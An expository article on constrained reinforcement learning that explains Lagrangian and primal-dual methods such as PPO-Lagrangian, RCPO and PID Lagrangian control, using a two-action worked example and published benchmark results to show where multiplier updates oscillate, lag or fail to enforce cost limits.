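# Primal and primal-dual methods for constrained reinforcement learning: how they enforce safety costs and where each one fails

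## Constrained reinforcement learning and its Lagrangian

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can for a task while keeping a separately measured cost, which represents harm or waste, below a set limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe a factory robot arm that could damage itself, the plant or people nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

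The usual alternative is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and train on the result. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, observe that choosing the weight can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links the weight to the cost the trained agent incurs. A limit is easier to state, because an engineer can often say how many collisions are tolerable but rarely how many assembled parts a collision is worth.

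### Policies, returns and gradients

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, then receives a reward and observes the next state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. In most current work a neural network with parameters θ computes these probabilities. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. J_R(π) is the average return of π. The advantage of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following π, minus the expected return from following π from the start.

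A policy gradient method increases J_R by making small changes to θ. It runs the current policy, estimates the advantage Â of every action taken, and moves θ along the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â, the estimator given in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. The data come from the old policy and describe the new one only if the two are close, so one large step can badly degrade performance.

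Two standard algorithms guard against this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives both objectives. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the estimated improvement subject to a cap on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaces the explicit cap with clipping. It clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move further.

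### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to all this a cost for each step and a limit d. J_C(π) is the expected total cost under π, the exact counterpart of J_R(π), and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the methods. Much of the theoretical literature instead requires an expected utility of at least b, which is equivalent to the form used here if cost is minus utility and d is minus b. When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy. The learning methods are for problems where one or both of those conditions fail.

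J_C is an expectation, so the limit applies to the average over episodes, and any single episode may exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. They also tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots, with the same limit of 25 and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

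These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem that averages hide bad episodes, and the arithmetic of the 90-and-10 policy is a better demonstration. In eight of the nine pairings of algorithm and task, the mean cost was above 25, so those policies also failed the ordinary constraint. Only CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, had a mean within the limit (19, on one task). Its worst tenth averaged 139, and its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

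Theory and benchmarks also measure cost differently. Most theorems concern discounted cost, while Tetteh and Fleming, like the benchmark, add up undiscounted cost over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A bound proved for one quantity does not directly apply to the other.

A problem with one state and one-step episodes can illustrate every method. The agent chooses "fast", with reward 1 and cost 1, or "slow", with reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit d is 0.4. A policy is then the probability p of choosing "fast", and J_R and J_C both equal p. The best feasible policy is p = 0.4, with reward 0.4. Each episode still costs either 0 or 1, so under this policy two in five episodes exceed the limit. No deterministic policy is optimal here, because always choosing "fast" is infeasible and always choosing "slow" earns nothing. Unconstrained problems always have a deterministic optimal policy, but the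 optimal policy of a CMDP is generally stochastic, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian charges a policy for cost above the limit, at a rate λ ≥ 0 called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed policy π, the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0 depends on whether π is feasible. If π is infeasible, J_C(π) − d is positive, and L decreases without bound as λ grows. If π is feasible, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L reaches its minimum at λ = 0, where it equals J_R(π). Maximising this minimum over π is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

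The dual problem reverses the order. It first maximises over policies at a fixed λ, which defines the dual function D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ), and then minimises D over λ ≥ 0. At a fixed λ, the maximisation is an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem whose reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost, so any standard algorithm can be used. D is also convex, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, and it has only one variable per constraint, however large the policy network is.

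For a feasible policy, the penalty is never positive, so L is at least J_R. D(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward for every λ. The smallest value of D may be strictly greater than that reward, and the difference between them is called the duality gap.

In the example, L = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ. When λ < 1, L is largest at p = 1, so D = 1 − 0.6λ. When λ > 1, L is largest at p = 0, so D = 0.4λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where D reaches its minimum of 0.4. This equals the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero.

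### Why the gap is zero, and where that stops being true

This result is surprising for problems with many steps, because J_R is not a concave function of the policy and the usual theorems of convex optimisation do not apply. Paternain and colleagues proved it under three assumptions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. Some policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin, which is the Slater condition. Finally, the policy must be able to assign any distribution of actions to any state, without the restrictions of a particular network.

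The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is also convex, because any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some third policy. That policy's reward and cost are then the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which together with the Slater condition makes the duality gap zero.

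In the example, the best reward equals d until d reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. The slope of that curve at d = 0.4 is 1, which is also the best multiplier. It helps to think of λ as the reward lost, at the margin, for each unit by which the limit tightens. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced such curves for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by training policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. The slopes differed between tasks and along the curve within a task, so a weight that suits one limit may be quite wrong for another limit on the same task.

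In practice, policies are neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. If the network can match any policy to within ε, measured as the total difference in action probabilities at a state, then solving the dual loses at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where the constant is larger when the optimal Lagrange multiplier is larger. They conclude that parametrising the policy loses almost nothing. This seems optimistic for long tasks, because at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is already 100, so ε has to be very small for the bound to be useful. They also concede that the networks in common use mostly output the mean of a distribution and perhaps its variance, so they cannot match arbitrary policies.

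Their experiment illustrates both the theorem and its dependence on the policy class. An agent on a grid could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly at each step, the gap almost vanished. When they took a single policy gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of grid cells alike, left larger gaps, and with the coarsest policy the agent never learned a successful route.

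The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. In robust versions of the problem, the policy must do well under the worst case in a range of possible transition models, and the duality gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which the gap is positive but closes when the range shrinks to a single model.

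### The right weight does not select the right policy

A zero gap means that the best feasible reward equals the minimum of D, but a practitioner needs a policy, and maximising the Lagrangian at the best multiplier may not give the right one. In the example the best multiplier is 1, and at λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 0.4 for every p. Always choosing "fast" therefore maximises it just as well as p = 0.4 does, despite incurring two and a half times the permitted cost. At λ = 0.99 the unique maximiser is p = 1, and at λ = 1.01 it is p = 0, so no fixed multiplier singles out p = 0.4, the policy that solves the problem.

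In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state the general result that the optimal policies of the constrained problem are among the maximisers of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other maximisers may not be optimal or even feasible. In their example, an agent moves among three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and its objective is to spend as much time as possible in the remaining one. The best multiplier for each constraint is 1, and at those values the Lagrangian is the same for every policy.

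Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a good reason to expect such ties outside toy problems too. At the best multiplier, the penalised problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem needs a stochastic policy, as it often does, that policy must also maximise the penalised objective, so the two policies tie.

Spoor and colleagues, following earlier work, call the penalised problem at the best multiplier "equivalent" to the constrained one. The two problems have the same optimal value, but a policy that is optimal for the penalised problem need not solve the constrained one. In their experiments, a fixed multiplier controlled cost only loosely. With a multiplier selected for a limit of 25, average costs on four navigation tasks ranged from 4.75 to 28.05. Ties between policies need not be the cause, since cost also varied considerably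 between random seeds, and a multiplier chosen from a finite sweep is only approximately the best one.

Updating λ continually does better than fixing it when performance is averaged over time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent which keeps updating the multiplier, and always follows a maximiser for its current value, meets the limit on average and earns close to the best reward. In the example, it would alternate between p = 1 and p = 0 and choose "fast" in about 40% of episodes. But none of the policies it alternates between could be kept on its own as the solution. The standard remedy is a mixture policy, which draws one of the stored policies at random for each episode, but this has its own drawbacks.

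### How large the multiplier can be

An algorithm that searches for λ needs to know how far to look. The Slater condition supplies the answer. It requires some policy π̄ with J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ, where the slack ξ is positive. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that every best multiplier λ* then satisfies

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ,

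where π* is an optimal feasible policy. In words, the best multiplier is at most the reward gap divided by the slack. The proof is short. Because the duality gap is zero, J_R(π*) equals D(λ*). D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, so it is at least L(π̄, λ*), and this in turn is at least J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ. Rearranging gives the bound.

If π̄ is the policy with p = 0 in the example, the reward gap and the slack are both 0.4. The bound is then 0.4/0.4 = 1, which in this case equals the best multiplier.

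In practice nobody knows J_R(π*) in advance, so the bound has to use the largest possible reward in the numerator instead, which can make it very loose. Suppose the safety cost of "slow" were 0.39 instead of 0. The slack would be 0.01 and the bound would be 1/0.01 = 100, but the optimal multiplier would be only about 1.64, so capping λ at the bound would barely limit it.

Ding and colleagues consider the Slater condition mild because one usually knows some policy that is strictly inside the limit. This is reasonable for most budgets, but the condition fails when the limit is zero, a natural choice when the cost counts collisions. Cost cannot be negative, so no policy can be below that limit. In the example with d = 0, every λ ≥ 1 minimises D, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

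### What it means for training to be safe

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy, but training produces a sequence of policies, π_1 to π_K. A claim that the constraint is satisfied can therefore have three different meanings.

- **A feasible final policy:** J_C(π_K) ≤ d. This is enough when training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody.
- **A feasible average over training:** the mean of J_C(π_1), …, J_C(π_K) is at most d. Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods deliver a statement of this kind, up to a small error.
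- **Feasibility at every update:** J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k. This is the natural demand when the agent learns on a physical machine.

Feasibility at every update implies the other two. A feasible average does not guarantee a feasible final policy or feasibility at every update. In the example, suppose training alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.8. The average cost is 0.4, which equals the limit, and the average reward is 0.4, which equals the optimum. But every second policy incurs twice the permitted cost, and the final policy either exceeds the limit or earns no reward.

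Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation and distinguish two kinds of regret. Weak regret sums the violations with their signs, so a cautious episode offsets a dangerous one, while strong regret sums only the positive parts. Over 100 episodes of the alternating sequence, the weak regret for the constraint is 0 and the strong regret is 50 × 0.4 = 20. They point out that a vehicle that has hit a wall gains nothing from driving too carefully in the next episode, and that almost all earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods were for weak regret.

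Keeping every update feasible requires prior knowledge. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) adopt feasibility at every update as their formal requirement and assume they start with a policy that satisfies the limit with a margin under every model of the environment compatible with the designer's prior knowledge. This is much stronger than the Slater condition, which requires only that a policy with slack exist. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, since the first policy must be safe before there are any data to test it. Even then, single episodes can exceed the limit because J_C is an expectation.

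Claims about when a particular algorithm satisfies the safety limit can conflict. Vignola and colleagues place CPO among the methods that secure safety only at convergence, whereas Achiam and colleagues claim near-satisfaction of the limit at every update. How far these claims conflict depends largely on how close "near" is and on the approximations that the practical algorithm makes.

### Two families of methods

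Primal-dual methods differ from primal methods in keeping a learned multiplier, λ, from one policy update to the next. They improve the policy on the Lagrangian for the current λ, then raise λ if the measured cost was above the limit or lower it, though never below zero, if the cost was under. Dual descent is the variant that solves the penalised problem almost completely before each change to λ. Primal methods act on the policy directly. They may restrict each step to policies predicted to be feasible, project an unsafe step back towards the feasible set, switch between improving reward and reducing cost, or add a barrier that steepens near the limit. CPO is a primal method even though its solver computes a multiplier, because it discards that multiplier after each update.

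Both families must estimate J_C from a finite number of episodes. In the example, with p at exactly 0.4 and 100 episodes per update, the measured average cost has a standard deviation of about 0.05. It will commonly fall between 0.3 and 0.5, so an algorithm at the optimum will appear to violate the constraint in nearly half of its updates.

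## How PPO-Lagrangian learns its penalty weight

PPO-Lagrangian is the simplest primal-dual method. It trains the policy with ordinary PPO on the Lagrangian and updates λ once per round. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the implementation in the open-source library OmniSafe, lists simplicity as an advantage and says the same additions work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also warns of overshoot and sensitivity to settings. Both problems come largely from how λ changes.

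### One training round

At the start of round k, the agent has a policy π_k and a multiplier λ_k. It runs π_k for a fixed number of steps and records the rewards and costs. Spoor and colleagues used 20,000 steps, about 20 full-length episodes of a navigation task. The agent then uses two value networks, one trained on reward and the other on cost, to compute two advantages for each action, Â_R and Â_C. A positive Â_C means that the action adds cost.

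The policy update combines the two into a single advantage:

Â = (Â_R − λ Â_C) / (1 + λ).

If an action has Â_R = 2 and Â_C = 1, its combined advantage at λ = 0 is 2, and PPO makes the action more probable. The combined advantage falls to 0.5 at λ = 1 and to −0.25 at λ = 3, where PPO makes the action less probable. Dividing by 1 + λ does not change these signs, but it makes the weights on the two advantages add up to 1, which stops the policy gradient from growing in proportion to λ.

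*Lagrangian Methods*, from another open-source library, SafePO, gives the combined advantage in this form. OmniSafe instead adds the two terms inside the loss, and its code clips only the reward term. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for large policy changes that increase reward, but not for large changes that reduce cost.

The multiplier update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (J_C − d)),

where J_C is the mean cost of the recorded episodes and η is the multiplier's learning rate. This is a gradient step that lowers the Lagrangian, whose slope in λ is −(J_C − d). The limit d appears nowhere else in the algorithm. The policy update has no direct information about whether the current policy is feasible, and depends on λ for all of it.

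Adding up these updates over K rounds shows that the sum of J_C − d is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/η, because the maximum with zero can only raise λ. If λ stays bounded, any excess in the average measured cost therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. So the method tends to meet the cost limit on average over training, but the bound doesn't guarantee this for any single round.

### What implementations add

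OmniSafe starts λ at 0.00001 or higher, never lets it fall below 0, and lets the user choose the optimiser. The user can also cap λ, but there is no cap by default. SafePO uses a cost limit of 25, starts λ at 0.001, and updates it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.035.

Adam is an optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides the average by their typical size. SafePO uses it to smooth the updates to λ, but the division also discards most of the information about how large the violation is. In the library's example, episodes have a cost of 50, which is 25 above the limit. With a learning rate of 0.035, a plain gradient step would raise λ by 0.875. Adam's first step raises it by about 0.035, and the increase would be the same if the excess were 250. At that pace, λ needs about 29 rounds to reach 1. λ is also no longer a running total of the violations, so the bound on the average cost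 no longer applies.

### Why the policy must settle before the multiplier moves

The λ update is well founded if J_C is the cost of a policy π_λ that already maximises the Lagrangian at the current λ. A small rise in λ then changes the dual function D(λ) directly, by increasing the penalty, and indirectly, by changing the best policy. The envelope theorem shows that the indirect effect is zero to first order, because π_λ was already at a maximum. The slope of D is therefore −(J_C(π_λ) − d), and adding η(J_C − d) to λ is gradient descent on D. Because D is convex, suitably small steps lead to its minimum.

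Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, used this theorem to analyse an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). He combined the theorem with stochastic approximation theory for several timescales, which covers coupled noisy updates that run at very different speeds. According to Spoor and colleagues, the algorithm updates λ on a slower timescale than the critic and the policy.

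In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) state the conditions on the learning rates. Each rate must sum to infinity over training, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's must go to zero, which makes λ effectively constant while the policy adapts. Under these conditions and some standard stability assumptions, they prove that the policy and λ converge with probability 1 to a fixed point. That point is feasible if every local minimum of J_C is feasible, that is, if an agent that only reduced cost could never get stuck above the limit.

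The guarantee is local, because the Lagrangian of a neural network policy can have many local maxima. It is also asymptotic, with no bound on the number of rounds or on the constraint violations before convergence. *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, 2012) proves a similar result for long-run average costs and tests its algorithm on routing in a queueing network.

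Common implementations do not meet these conditions. OmniSafe's code sets the learning rate for the multiplier λ once and has no schedule to shrink it. SafePO lists learning rates of 0.035 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy, a ratio above 100 when it should be near zero. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the policy takes many gradient steps per round and λ takes only one, but nothing in the set-up enforces the separation that the proof requires.

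### RCPO and its torque experiment

RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues, is closely related to PPO-Lagrangian. It is designed for limits on quantities such as average torque or the probability of a crash, which need not obey the step-by-step recursion that a critic relies on. RCPO therefore trains the policy and a single critic on the discounted penalised reward r − λc, and updates λ from the true constraint, measured over whole episodes. The convergence proof still holds if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the true constraint. In practice, PPO-Lagrangian similarly trains the policy on discounted advantages but updates λ from undiscounted episode costs.

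In a small grid world, where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, RCPO learned faster and with less variance than a Lagrangian method without the guiding critic. The main experiment used six simulated robots, trained with PPO for one million steps with average torque limited to 25%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell gives the final torque, then the reward.

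| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26.0%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

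RCPO finished under the limit on three robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. This is good evidence that an adaptive weight can get close to a limit on varied tasks without a separate search for each task. The evidence that RCPO gets more reward than a well-chosen fixed weight is weaker, because the fixed weights tested were very far apart. On HalfCheetah, the reward fell from 2462.1 at λ = 0.00001 to −0.4 at λ = 0.1, and the experiment tested no weight in between.

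The most awkward result is on Walker2d, where the robot was already within the limit without a penalty, yet RCPO lost more than four fifths of the reward and ended slightly above the limit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that Walker2d is the exception but do not explain why.

The paper also reports decaying the multiplier's learning rate, initially 5 × 10⁻⁷, by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ to avoid oscillations. Even applying that factor at every one of the million steps would lower the rate by only 0.1%, so the rate was effectively constant and any stability must have come from its small size.

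### Where the oscillation comes from

The two-action example shows how the updates can circle the solution without reaching it. Its Lagrangian, (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ, has slope 1 − λ in p and 0.4 − p in λ. Suppose the agent adjusts p directly, measures cost exactly, and takes both gradient steps at once with the same size η:

p_{k+1} = p_k + η(1 − λ_k)

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η(p_k − 0.4).

Write u = p − 0.4 and v = λ − 1 for the distances from the solution. The updates become u_{k+1} = u_k − ηv_k and v_{k+1} = v_k + ηu_k. Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

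u_{k+1}² + v_{k+1}² = (1 + η²)(u_k² + v_k²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²) and rotates the point (u, v) by arctan η. At η = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%. While λ is below 1, the policy chooses "fast" more and more often, and the resulting excess cost pushes λ above 1. The policy then starts choosing "fast" less often, but λ keeps rising until p falls below 0.4.

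When training starts from p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the swings grow until p reaches 0 after about 280 steps. They stop growing because a probability cannot fall below 0. Training then settles into a loop in which p moves between 0 and about 0.87 and λ between about 0.57 and 1.5. λ returns to roughly the same value after each loop, so p averages about 0.4, and the excess cost at the peaks is offset by cost below the limit elsewhere in the loop.

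Alternating the updates stops the swings from growing but does not make them fade. If the agent updates λ first and uses the new value in the policy step, the distance varies by about 5% within a cycle and then returns to where it was.

Implementations differ in whether they update λ before or after the policy. OmniSafe's list of function calls puts the λ update first, but its explanatory text puts it second. If λ is updated second, using costs from episodes collected before the policy changed, the two updates are in effect simultaneous. In the example, whether the oscillation grows depends on whether the updates are simultaneous.

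Updating the multiplier more slowly does not stop the policy from oscillating in this example. With simultaneous updates and step sizes of 0.1 for p and 0.001 for λ, λ nearly converges, staying within about 0.04 of 1, but p keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.8. The usual two-timescale theorem assumes that the policy learned at a fixed λ changes smoothly as λ changes, but here that policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1.

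The example is extreme because it has no curvature to damp the swings. But the Lagrangian of every CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure, so the weakness is not limited to this problem. Larger experiments also fit the pattern of good averages. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks at two limits each, and its average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases, by at most 2.75. Those averages cover ten seeds and the last 5% of training, so high and low rounds can cancel out.

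### Late to rise and slow to fall

PPO can discover a high-reward but unsafe behaviour within a few rounds, and λ starts to rise only after the agent has incurred the cost. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this delay the dual-lag effect and propose measuring it by the number of rounds a policy takes to become feasible again after a violation begins. With Adam and SafePO's settings, λ takes 29 rounds to reach 1, which is 580,000 environment steps at 20,000 steps per round. Until then the penalty may be too weak to change the agent's behaviour.

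Adam's averaging also delays the fall in λ after the policy becomes feasible. With Adam's usual settings, the running average of the cost minus the limit keeps 90% of its previous value at each update. If the cost has been 25 above the limit for a long time and then drops to 5 below it, the average stays positive for about 17 more rounds, and λ keeps rising during that time.

Even without Adam, λ can rise much faster than it falls. Cost cannot be negative, so J_C − d can be a large positive number but is never below −d. If the limit d is zero, λ can never fall. With a limit of 25, one round at a cost of 225 raises λ by 200η, and undoing that takes eight rounds at zero cost.

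When λ is too high, the agent gives up reward it could have earned within the cost limit, and it may not recover that reward even after λ falls. Tessler and colleagues argue that a large penalty early in training can make the agent focus only on the constraint and settle quickly in a poor local optimum. They were criticizing fixed weights, but an adaptive weight that overshoots creates the same risk.

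### Limits that no policy can meet

If even the safest policy exceeds the limit, λ rises at every step. For example, if "slow" cost 0.5 instead of 0, no policy could meet the limit d = 0.4, and at η = 0.1 λ would grow by at least 0.01 per step for as long as training continued. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy gradient from exploding, but at λ = 99 the reward has a weight of only 1%. If the cost of "slow" then fell to 0, λ would still need at least 2,450 steps to return to 1.

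The same thing can happen when a feasible policy exists but training fails to find it. A heavier penalty does not always help training find one. In the torque experiment, Humanoid with a fixed weight of 100 used 30.5% torque, more than with no penalty, and its reward fell from 617.1 to 119.4.

A cap on λ stops its growth, but once λ reaches the cap, it can't rise further to enforce the limit. Tessler and colleagues say that if gradient descent on cost can get stuck at an infeasible policy, the constraint only regularises the policy, and the cap sets the maximum strength of that regularisation. A cap can also be too low to enforce an attainable limit. In the original example, any cap below 1 leaves "always fast" as the best response.

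### Noise, reward scale and settings

Noise in the measured cost directly affects λ, and because λ cannot fall below zero, the noise raises its average. For example, if a policy's true cost is 24 under a limit of 25, the constraint is satisfied and λ should be 0. But if the measured cost varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 5, some measurements exceed the limit and raise λ, while the floor at zero limits how far the others can lower it. With plain gradient updates at η = 0.035 and an unchanged policy, λ would average about 0.34.

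Reward scale matters because λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the best multiplier would be 10, and λ would take ten times as long to reach it from zero at the same learning rate. Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as invariant to reward scale, which is true of the solution it aims for but not of the time it takes to reach that solution.

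Spoor and colleagues correct for scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that the two have equal weight at λ = 1. The learned λ then has a similar meaning across tasks, but it no longer directly measures the reward given up per unit reduction in cost. Normalising the rewards is simpler, but it did not consistently help in SafePO's experiments, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks.

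There are no agreed settings for λ's starting value or learning rate. Spoor and colleagues start λ at 1, while Tessler and colleagues start it at 0 for the robots and at 0.6 in the grid world, to shorten the early phase of training. According to OmniSafe, a high starting value or learning rate can leave the agent with low reward, while a low one can lead to constraint violations.

The example shows why no single rate solves both problems. At η = 0.1 and p = 1, λ climbs from 0 to 1 in about 17 steps, but with simultaneous updates the later swings grow by 37% per cycle. At η = 0.01, the swings grow by only about 3% per cycle, but the climb takes about 167 steps, during which the agent always chooses "fast".

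## How PID control and augmented Lagrangians damp the oscillation

The ordinary multiplier update has a single setting, its learning rate η, and no value of η lets λ respond quickly without oscillating. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute the problem to the form of the update and replace that update with PID control, a method from control engineering. A similar fix, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective.

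### The multiplier as a controller

A controller measures how far a system is from its target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as cruise control adjusts a car's throttle. Here the measurement is J_C, the target is d and the input is λ. The ordinary update is called integral control because, apart from the floor at zero, it sets λ to its starting value plus η times the sum of all past values of J_C − d.

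Such a sum peaks only when the cost falls back to the limit, so the cost then swings well below it. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. Throughout training, λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

Their replacement is a PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k).

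Here Δ_k = J_C(π_k) − d is the current excess cost, I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k) is its running total, and ∂_k = max(0, J_C(π_k) − J_C(π_{k−1})) is the latest rise in cost. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary update with η = K_I.

The proportional term depends on the current excess cost and is zero when the cost equals the limit. When the cost is below the limit, the term is negative and immediately starts to lower λ. The derivative term can raise λ before any violation. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25 and I_k is still zero. The proportional term contributes −5K_P and the derivative term 10K_D, so λ becomes positive if K_D is more than half of K_P. The derivative term is set to zero when the cost falls, so that it does not hinder the decrease.

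The integral term is still necessary. In the two-action example, a proportional term alone would hold the policy where K_P(p − 0.4) = 1. With K_P = 10, p would stay at 0.5, above the limit of 0.4.

### Damping in the two-action example

Write λ_k = I_k + K(p_k − 0.4), where I now stands for the part of λ that the integral term builds up and K is the proportional gain. Let u = p − 0.4 as before, and let w = I − 1. With simultaneous updates of size η,

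u_{k+1} = (1 − ηK)u_k − ηw_k

w_{k+1} = w_k + ηu_k.

When K is below 2, the point (u, w) still spirals. Each step multiplies the spiral's size by √(1 − ηK + η²) on average over a cycle, so the spiral shrinks exactly when K is greater than η.

At η = 0.1, a gain of K = 0.1 only stops the swings from growing. K = 1 halves them about every 15 steps, and at K = 2 the policy returns to p = 0.4 without oscillating. Higher gains slow convergence. At K = 10, the error takes about 68 steps to halve because the proportional term holds p so close to 0.4 that little error is left for the integral to accumulate. Above about K = 20, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the swings grow again. Stooke and colleagues add the newest error to the integral before the policy step, and with that ordering any positive K below a similar limit damps the oscillation.

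The proportional term also shortens the slow start. If the agent always chooses "fast" and the integral starts at zero, λ passes 1 after 7 steps with K = 1, compared with 17 steps under the ordinary update.

The same effect appears in a general equation. If the policy parameters θ and the multiplier change continuously, the ordinary method obeys

θ″ + Aθ′ + α(J_C − d)∇J_C = 0, where A = λ∇²J_C − ∇²J_R.

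The primes denote rates of change over training, and α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back to the limit, and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the oscillations die out if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. In the example, J_R and J_C are both linear in p, so A is zero. Proportional control adds K∇J_C∇J_Cᵀ to A, which resists any movement that changes the cost. Stooke and colleagues derived this for a constraint that holds with equality and left a rigorous analysis of the full PID rule to future work.

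### Rescaling the gradients

Because the best λ scales with the reward, the gains and the starting value of λ must scale with it too if training is to run as before. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues follow the gradient

(∇J_R − λβ∇J_C) / (1 + λ), where β = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|.

Spoor and colleagues adopted this rescaling. On PointGoal1, a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 without changing the gains. The three learning curves nearly coincided with β but differed dramatically without it.

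The rescaling formula has a weakness near any policy that is locally best for reward. ∇J_R is close to zero there, so the rescaled cost gradient is also close to zero, however unsafe the policy is.

### What the PID experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. The robots ranged from a simple point to the 12-jointed Doggo, and the cost limits ranged from 25 to 200. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Their safety measure, like strong regret, summed only the excess above the limit. On all four tasks, proportional control reduced this total when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional gain made little difference.

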